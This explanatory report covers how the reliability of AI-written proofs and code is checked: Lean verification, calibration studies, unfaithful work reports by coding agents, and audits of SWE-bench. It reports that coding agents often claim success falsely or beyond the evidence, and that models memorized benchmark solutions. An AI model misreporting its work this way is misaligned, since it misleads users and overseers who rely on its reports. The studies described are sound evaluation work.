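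The ideas need not be very unusual. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrow sliver. The proof includes a new technique, but according to Leech and colleagues, the manuscript presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Models also tend to combine existing concepts when they propose research ideas, and here that approach led to a major result.

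Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for every problem on which the model made progress. That is still cheap for a result of this kind, if someone can tell which attempts succeeded.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

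About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts included Lean code (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

### What the check has to measure

A verifier, which is a check outside the model's own opinion, can turn a low success rate into a usable one. Let s be the share of attempts that are right, and f the share of wrong attempts that the check passes by mistake. If the check passes every right attempt, the share of accepted results that are right is

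s / (s + (1 − s) × f).

| Attempts that are right | Accepted results that are right, f = 1% | Accepted results that are right, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% |
| 6% | 86% | 39% |
| 3% | 76% | 24% |

The first two rows use the rates from the invented example, in which a novelty prompt lowered the success rate of original programs from 80% to 30%. The rate in the third row is close to the share of problems that OpenAI's model fully solved, and the rate in the fourth is close to the share of changes that Karpathy's agent kept.

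When most attempts are right, a check that misses one wrong answer in ten is good enough for many purposes, but at a success rate of 6%, most of the answers it accepts are wrong. If a novelty prompt lowers the success rate, its user therefore needs a stricter check to get equally reliable results. Rejecting some good results does less harm, as long as it is easy to make more attempts.

When Lean checks whether code proves the statement written in it, f is close to zero, apart from rare bugs in Lean itself. But that statement may differ from the theorem in the manuscript. According to Xena's post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 of OpenAI's theorems have Lean code, but in about 38 of these cases the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript presents a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main statement in its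 code is only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a manuscript comes with Lean code could easily assume that a computer has checked the main result.

Someone therefore has to compare the two statements. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still have to do this. Comparing the statements can be much less work than checking the proof. For example, the Lean statement of the result on the zeta function is nine lines long, and the manuscript is 199 pages.

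Choosing the exact statement to be proved or disproved before the model starts is safer. For a test on 68 open conjectures, Epoch AI took 50 formal statements from an existing library, generated the rest automatically and had a mathematician review those. A model succeeds only if a proof checker accepts its proof or disproof of the exact statement it was given. A programmer can do something similar by writing tests before asking for an unusual solution and keeping the agent from changing them.

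Without a mechanical check, even careful readers can miss a false result. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. The company at first thought the answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, warns that success in mathematics may depend on having answers that a computer can check, and so may not carry over to other fields. He also complains that the failure rate is unknown. OpenAI's count of attempted problems partly answers that complaint, but not his warning about other fields. Programming is only partly like mathematics here, because a computer can check a program's speed and output but not whether a new feature is interesting. Pressing an agent for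 a faster sorting routine is therefore more likely to work than pressing it for a more interesting app.

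## Does a model know when its code is wrong?

In recent studies, models were too optimistic about their own code. This was true of all three signals that a programmer without a good test might rely on: the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, the percentage it gives when asked how confident it is, and a coding agent's report that a task is done. A coding agent is a model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. Token probabilities and stated percentages usually separated working code from failing code only a little better than chance, and more than a third of the agents' reports in one 2026 sample contained a false or unsupported claim.

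### Scoring confidence

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. The Brier score works on single answers. It compares each confidence p_i with the result y_i, which is 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails:

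Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)².

Lower is better for both. A third measure, AUC, depends only on how the risk scores rank the programs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing program gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen working one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose again that a model writes ten programs and six of them work.

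| Confidence the model gives | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four work), 40% for five (two work) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% for the six that work, 85% for the four that fail | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

If 60% of a model's programs work and it gives each one a 60% chance of working, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which programs to check. A model that gives 95% to its working programs and 85% to its failing ones is badly calibrated, yet someone who knew to check every program rated below 90% would catch every failure.

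### Confidence in each token

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder. The models wrote short Python programs for HumanEval+ (164 tasks) and MBPP+ (378 tasks), and longer ones that use many outside libraries for BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks). For the two sets of short tasks, the researchers computed 17 signals of uncertainty for each program. Some used the token probabilities, some measured how much repeated attempts at a task differed, and two came from asking a model judge how likely the program was to pass.

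The AUC of the best signal for each model on each set of short tasks ranged from 0.598 to 0.696, meaning that even the best signal ranked a failing program as riskier than a working one only 60% to 70% of the time. These figures are slightly too high, because picking the best of 17 signals after seeing the results favors signals that did well by chance. No signal was best for every model and task set, so a programmer couldn't know in advance which one to use.

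For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, a signal computed from the prompt alone scored 0.70, higher than the other 17 signals. The little information these signals provide may therefore be partly about how hard the task is, rather than whether the particular program has a mistake.

One of the paper's examples shows why a model can be confident in a wrong program. The task, in simplified form, is to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold t. CodeLlama wrote two solutions. One compared every pair of elements in the list, and the other compared only neighbors.

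```python
def has_close(xs, t):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(xs)):
            if abs(xs[i] - xs[j]) < t:
                return True
    return False
```

```python
def has_close(xs, t):
    for i in range(len(xs) - 1):
        if abs(xs[i] - xs[i + 1]) < t:
            return True
    return False
```

For the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the program with two loops returns True, because 1.0 and 1.2 are only 0.2 apart. The program with one loop incorrectly returns False, because it only compares adjacent numbers (1.0 with 5.0, and 5.0 with 1.2). CodeLlama's average token confidence was similar for the two solutions. Every token in the wrong program plausibly follows the ones before it, and the program would be right if it sorted the list first. The mistake is in what the whole program does, which no single token's probability measures.

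CodeLlama's average confidence also differed little between working and failing programs. On HumanEval+, its mean token confidence was 96.2% for working programs and 95.6% for failing ones. The gap was wider for the least confident tenth of the tokens, at 70.3% against 65.1%, but the two groups still overlapped heavily. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama was more confident in its failures (95.6%) than in its successes (94.3%).

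A programmer who accepted only the most confident tenth of the programs would have had very uneven results:

| Model and tasks | All programs that pass | Most confident tenth that pass |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 46.0% | 65.8% |
| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, BigCodeBench | 8.2% | 0% |

Picking a tenth of the BigCodeBench programs (114) at random would have given about seven working programs from CodeLlama and nine from Qwen2.5-Coder.

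Rejecting low-confidence code would also tend to remove the original programs that a novelty prompt is meant to produce. A model may assign low probability to a program's tokens because the program is wrong, or only because it is unusual.

### Attempts to fix the confidence

Instruction tuning did not make a model's confidence a reliable sign that its code worked. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models on MBPP+. OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs rose from 86.9% to 92.2% with tuning, while its AUC stayed close to 0.5. The base version of DeepSeek-Coder was more confident in failing programs than in working ones, with an AUC of 0.44. Tuning raised its AUC to 0.57 but also made it more confident in its failing programs.

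Recalibration looks much more successful at first. The researchers took programs whose results they knew, fitted a curve that converts raw confidence into a chance of passing, and applied it to other programs. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, this cut the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. But 46% of CodeLlama's programs passed, and someone who gave every program a 46% chance would score 0.46 × 0.54, which is also 0.248. The Brier skill score makes this comparison explicit:

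skill = 1 − Brier score / (r × (1 − r)),

where r is the share of programs that pass. CodeLlama's skill after recalibration was about 0.001, and the highest in the whole experiment was 0.041. In terms of the ten invented programs, recalibration changed "90% for all ten" into something very close to "60% for all ten".

Repeated attempts helped more, but after 50 attempts at each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks, the models still had no passing program for about 45 to 90 of them. For the other tasks, someone still needs a test to find a program that works.

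Rathnasuriya and Yang also prompted the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", with a high penalty for mistakes. One task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder answered with a program that checks for the sum of two squares, which wrongly accepts 2. The researchers saw the same reluctance to abstain in all four models, but they don't report how often it occurred.

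These models are far smaller than those most programmers use in late 2026. They wrote each program in one go, while a current agent can run its code, read the error and try again. A larger model may also be better at judging its own work. Rathnasuriya and Yang chose open models because their methods need token probabilities and the activity inside the network, which companies often hide.

That internal activity may hold more information than the output. In many of the middle and later layers of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, it was more spread out for failing programs than for working ones. This is a difference between averages, not yet a working detector. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) takes the idea further by training a simple classifier on the internal state of small coding agents at each action to predict whether they will complete the task.

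### Confidence stated as a percentage

People who use a commercial model can still ask it how sure it is. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each write 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks with security risks. In separate requests, they asked each model for the probability that its program worked and the probability that it was secure, then ran ordinary tests and simulated attacks on the programs.

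On average, the models were more than 90% confident that their programs worked (calculated from the published gaps between confidence and results). But only 54% of Gemini's programs worked, 36% of GPT-4o-mini's and 14% of Qwen's. The models were less confident that their programs were secure, and their calibration errors for security were smaller. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that models estimate security more reliably than correctness. However, when most programs fail, lower confidence reduces the calibration error even if the model can't tell which programs are insecure.

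Part of the measured overconfidence about security must come from how the researchers scored the answers. They told the model to assume that the program worked, but counted every broken program as insecure. When they left out the programs that failed the ordinary tests, the calibration error fell by 31% to 39%, for example from 0.46 to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini. The remaining error was still considerable, so running the tests before asking about security helps but does not make the answer trustworthy.

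About 34% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were insecure even though the model had rated them at least 80% likely to be secure. The paper's discussion treats this as the failure rate among the programs rated that highly, but the formula divides by all the programs. Since only about 14% of all the programs were secure, at least two-thirds of the highly rated ones must have been insecure.

Confidence was even less reliable in larger projects. Siddiq and colleagues asked the same models to repair known security flaws in real repositories, in four programming languages. The calibration error was between 0.60 and 0.89, up from between 0.25 and 0.46 on the self-contained tasks. Many patches failed to build, but the error was still about 0.5 among those that built. The repairs were a different kind of task, so size alone may not explain the increase. Still, a small program that fits into a single prompt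 looks like the easier case, and the models were badly overconfident there too.

### Agents that predict their own success

Newer and much larger models also overestimate their work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It could read the project but not run any code. In one version, it made its estimate before the work began. In another, it reviewed the finished change first, and in a third, it was told to look for bugs in the finished change before giving an estimate.

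| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after review | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished code did not help the reviewers tell success from failure. The AUC for ordinary reviews was between 0.51 and 0.58, slightly lower than for the estimates made beforehand, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible change reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent tried and failed to make a book catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that was looking for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

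Asking the reviewer to look for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 and brought its estimates closer to reality. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell by almost the same amount for working changes as for failing ones, so they were lower but no better at distinguishing the two. For the other two models, the estimates fell further for failing changes, but chance could explain that difference. Even with this prompt, GPT-5.2-Codex had a Brier score of 0.31 (lower is better), while giving every task a 35% chance of success would have scored 0.23.

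Asking several models would not have been safer. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The reviewers could not run code, which limits what these results imply for everyday use. An agent that can run a good set of tests has much better evidence than one that can only read the code, though it may not report that evidence accurately.

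### Reports that the work is done

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection, with the logs of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), they found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

Agents overstated their success in 69% of a separate set of 339 faulty claims, all of which users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. Many of these claims came after the agent had done real work. One agent, asked to fix a program that could not find its database tables, added code to create them and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The same errors came back because the new code discarded any database command that began with a comment, as all of them did. Another agent combined two sets of changes,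 passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. A third tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt.

Passing tests made these reports more convincing but didn't show that the task was complete. Resolving such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took less than six minutes. These figures exclude mistakes that nobody noticed, which may have caused more trouble.

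False reports by coding agents about their own work may be a growing share of the remaining problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 23% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That share rose over time while the overall rate of episodes fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. Developers may also have missed some false reports.

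*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests why an agent might report success when its code is wrong. The agent in the paper carried out tasks in business software by writing code. A wrong field name produced an error message, but a poor choice or a breach of company policy usually didn't, and the agent almost always reported success. Training on tests may teach an agent to treat a task as finished once the program runs. If so, an agent asked for an "interesting" feature should be especially likely to report success falsely, because a dull feature doesn't cause an error either.

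Developers now test for this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards, says the model is less likely than its predecessors to "falsely claim to have completed tasks". That is encouraging, but the result comes from the company's own simulated conversations and gives no rate for ordinary programming. The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when the harm seemed low. The sessions in SWE-chat date from January to April 2026, and according to Tang and colleagues, Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses they examined there. The 37% figure therefore mostly describes older Claude models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)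 adds that testers found its November models communicated more clearly, which makes a false claim easier to spot but doesn't make one less likely.

Checking a report against the log works better than asking how confident the agent is. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim with the log. When they asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With a guide to the common types of false claim, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. This method finds reports that misdescribe the work, but it can still pass an honest report about a program with an undiscovered bug.

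### Unfamiliar languages and unusual requests

A novelty prompt may lead a model away from the code it has seen most often. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), named after the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves, provides the closest evidence on models' confidence with unfamiliar material. Six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and rated their confidence in each answer. They were more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python and JavaScript, where their confidence was about right or too low. Weaker models were also more overconfident than stronger ones.

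Simple arithmetic could produce much of this. If a model gives 80% confidence whatever the language, it will be 10 points underconfident where it gets 90% right and 30 points overconfident where it gets 50% right. The paper does not settle whether the effect is purely statistical. Either way, stated confidence falls less than accuracy does, which is what matters to someone relying on it. The paper also reports a weaker effect when models wrote code in eight languages, perhaps because confidence is harder to measure in that task.

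Applying this to novelty prompts is an inference, because using a rare language differs from using a rare method in a common one. No published study appears to have measured how a novelty prompt changes a model's calibration. He and colleagues' creativity score includes stated confidence, but only for correct answers, so it cannot show whether confidence falls when more of the programs fail.

In the earlier invented example, the success rate fell from 80% to 30%. If the model still gave 80% confidence, its calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.5. If its confidence also fell to 30%, the user would at least know to check more carefully. Researchers could find out which happens by giving a model the same tasks with and without the prompt, asking for its confidence in each program and then running the tests.

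### The opposite error

Models can also underestimate themselves, as Goedecke argues and as Claude did at first on AES. On ordinary programming tasks, though, the evidence mostly suggests overconfidence. Across all the methods Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the estimates for failing attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts put it below 30%.

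A model could make both errors by judging tasks on their appearance, assuming that a famous unsolved problem is impossible and that a tidy change to a program is finished. This is a guess, since no experiment described here tested the same model on both kinds of task.

A model that is more willing to answer may decline fewer questions it could have answered correctly, but it may also give more wrong answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither had access to sources. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was about the same.

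Doubt that appears during the work is no more reliable. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 partway through tasks to estimate its chance of success, its average estimate fell from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 17% after three-quarters, well below its success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell by 46 points in the attempts that succeeded and by 38 points in those that failed. A rule that stopped the attempts with the steepest falls would have ended a larger share of the successful attempts than of the failing ones.

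## How is the reliability of AI-written code measured?

Models judge their own code poorly, so researchers measure its reliability in other ways. They run tests on it, ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept it, or track it for months afterward. These measures often give conflicting results. Maintainers may reject code that passes its tests, or accept code that doesn't match its description. Unusual solutions are especially hard to grade because the tests are often based on someone's earlier solution.

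### Working once or working every time

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass the tests. If we pick k of the attempts at random, the chance that at least one of them passes is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the chance that all of them pass is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is 0 if b is larger than a. Suppose 8 of 10 attempts pass. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, one contains only failures and 28 contain only successes, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%, and pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%.

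If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. The table shows both for the invented example, where original programs succeed 80% of the time with the plain prompt and 30% of the time with the novelty prompt.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
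| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |

This would look like a moderate loss if only pass@5 were reported, and a collapse if only pass^5 were. Pass@k is the better measure when the goal is to find one good novel solution, as long as a check can identify it and failures do little harm. For routine work, pass^k is the right measure. One failure in five is far too many, for example, when an agent updates a shop's prices every night and nobody looks at the result.

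Researchers have to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average them, because an overall success rate doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. A model that succeeds four times out of five on every task has an average of 80% and a pass^5 of 33%, and extra attempts make it more likely to solve each task at least once. A model that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the others has the same average, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80% because extra attempts don't change its results.

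### What the tests miss

Tests can run every line of a program and still miss a bug. For example, CodeLlama's faulty function for finding close numbers compares only neighboring numbers in a list. With a threshold of 0.5, it correctly returns True for the list 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 and False for 1.0, 5.0, 9.0. These two tests run all of its code, but only a list that separates the two close numbers reveals the mistake.

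Researchers can estimate how strong a set of tests is by running it on mutants, which are copies of a working program with one small deliberate error in each. If a mutant passes, the tests are too weak. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a system that uses mutants to improve its tests as it turns real programming sessions into benchmark tasks.

Tests that an agent writes for its own change need the same scrutiny. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that projects had accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the change made the code faster. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, guards against this by running the agent's tests on the original code and requiring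 them to fail (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026).

Other requirements are never tested. *SWE-Gate* (2026) built 303 repair tasks around constraints from real code reviews and checked whether each repair met the constraints separately from whether it worked. Of 644 repairs that worked, 221 (34%) broke at least one constraint. The true share of unsatisfactory repairs could be higher, because the benchmark covers only constraints that a computer can check.

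Some faults do no harm until someone changes the program again. In one FrontierCode task, an agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output is correct now, but if someone later makes the function write warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each. No test of the program's current behavior can detect this, but a reader who knows why the function exists would notice it immediately.

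Damage elsewhere in a program is easier to test for, since a project can rerun its old tests after each change. But those tests can catch only damage to behavior they cover. In *Merged, Not Measured*, nearly half of the accepted changes altered what the software did on inputs their tests didn't cover.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, the standard measure of coding ability was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark. A model receives a problem report and the project's code from before the repair. It passes if its change satisfies hidden tests, which check that the repair works and that everything else still does.

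In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, starting with bad tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular solution.
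- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem report didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages apply only to the problems that were hard for o3, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. The faulty problems, about 82 in total, make up about 16% of the full benchmark. That is enough to distort comparisons between leading models, because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

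The other reason was contamination. Models had seen the problems and solutions in training, so high scores partly measured memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that wasn't in the problem report, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes. Given one line of another problem, GPT-5.2 reproduced the official repair. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced solutions in detail.

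OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. The best score on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks (27.4%) broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. Some tests rejected valid solutions and others accepted incomplete ones. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable.

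By late 2026, developers were using several benchmarks, none of them dominant. Most used tasks that experts had written or reworked for the purpose.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 original tasks in five programming languages | Passing checks written from scratch for each task |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects, prepared by the people who run them | Meeting every essential requirement, with points for quality |
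| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 very large tasks, with up to 20 hours for each | A score from 0 to 100%, over five runs |

DeepSWE has replaced SWE-bench Pro in a widely used index of coding agents, according to a talk summary from the conference organizer AI Engineer. The details of FrontierSWE come from Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. New tasks reduce contamination only until they or their solutions leak into training data, so Cognition keeps its FrontierCode tasks private.

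### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A software project's maintainers review each proposed change, called a pull request, and merge it into the project, reject it or ask for improvements. In March 2026 the research group METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the 500 problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 wrote these pull requests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change, though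 they may have recognized some of the human ones.

In the main analysis, the maintainers saw only AI changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This shortcut was reasonable because, in a side check of 31 failed changes across 27 problems, the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for only one problem.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human solutions. METR treats this as a measure of how strict and inconsistent reviewers are, and divides every acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept a model's changes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores stay the same because all the human solutions pass the tests. If the same model passes the tests on 60% of the problems, the adjustment shrinks the gap between its test score and its acceptance rate from 26 points to 10.

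Across the five models, the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points, or 24.2 after METR adjusted for strict reviewers. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So even with the adjustment, around four in ten of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

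The 68% is based on only 47 solutions, and METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in that figure. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 30 points, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions.

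The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests: the change didn't solve the problem or contained bugs, it broke other code, or it was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many failures shifted from failed tests to rejections for quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. The gap between passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers was about as large when METR counted every change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so pickiness over small details doesn't explain it.

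METR also used the scores to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully in half of its attempts. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when tests judged the code and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both estimates are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, and it expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems. The reviewers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them not to mark changes down for missing tests, which favored the models.

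The results are also hard to apply to a small program, because all three projects are large and mature, with conventions that a newcomer can easily break. One programmer who commented on the study in *Are LLMs not getting better?* accepts every AI-written change in a one-person project and deals with the problems later, knowing that a large professional project would reject most of those changes. Breaking a convention matters less than a bug in a one-person project, so the gap there is probably smaller than 24 points, but nobody has measured it.

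No later study appears to have repeated METR's blind reviews with newer models. The closest substitute is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote criteria based on their own standards. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other changes earn points for quality. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

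These scores can't show whether METR's gap has shrunk, because they combine acceptance with quality points, the tasks are deliberately hard, and there is no baseline like METR's 68% from human solutions graded the same way. Cognition also sells coding agents and has its own model in the ranking. Still, the results suggest that even strong recent models often miss requirements that a maintainer considers obvious, such as fixing a second instance of the same bug.

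### What happens after a change is accepted

Maintainers in real projects have accepted a larger share of AI-written code than METR's did. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects on GitHub merged 71% of the pull requests from five older coding agents. The rate ranged from 84% for documentation to 55% for performance improvements. But users chose the agents' tasks and could ask for revisions, so the figure reflects people working with agents rather than agents alone.

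Acceptance does not prove that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* retested 30 accepted performance changes and found that 18 delivered the promised improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Retesting is the most direct way to find defects that survived review, but it takes a lot of work, so most studies of accepted code rely on evidence from the project's history.

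A revert, which undoes an earlier change, is the simplest trace to count. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The share of pull requests that were reverts had fallen slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but counting reverts misses faults that nobody noticed or that developers repaired without undoing the change. He, Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

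Another measure is how long the new lines last before someone changes or deletes them. In some published studies, agents' code lasts as long as human code or longer, and in others people change it sooner. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tried to find out why the results differ by analyzing the same 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways.

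Nearly every analysis found that code from agents working under close human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as separate evidence, people changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. When they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, that number fell to 3, which is no more than chance would produce. A programmer who rewrites a file may change a thousand lines with one decision, so treating each line as separate evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is.

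Other measurement details also had large effects. In the team's earlier study of the same lines, 30% of human lines were later modified, but the figure rose to 50% when the count included third-party code that people had copied into their projects. One version of a keyword search for security work matched "auth" in "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their changes, which made agents' code appear to need much more preventive maintenance.

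Even a perfect count of surviving lines would be hard to interpret. People change good code to add features, and they may leave bad code alone because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to change it. An ingenious solution that no one else understands could last for years. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses a more direct measure. An agent builds on a first change made by either a human or another agent, and tests show whether the second change works.

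| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Poor design and untested inputs |
| Maintainer's decision | Poor design and unstated requirements | Faults that are hard to see by reading |
| Reverts | Faults that led someone to undo the change | Faults that people repaired or never noticed |
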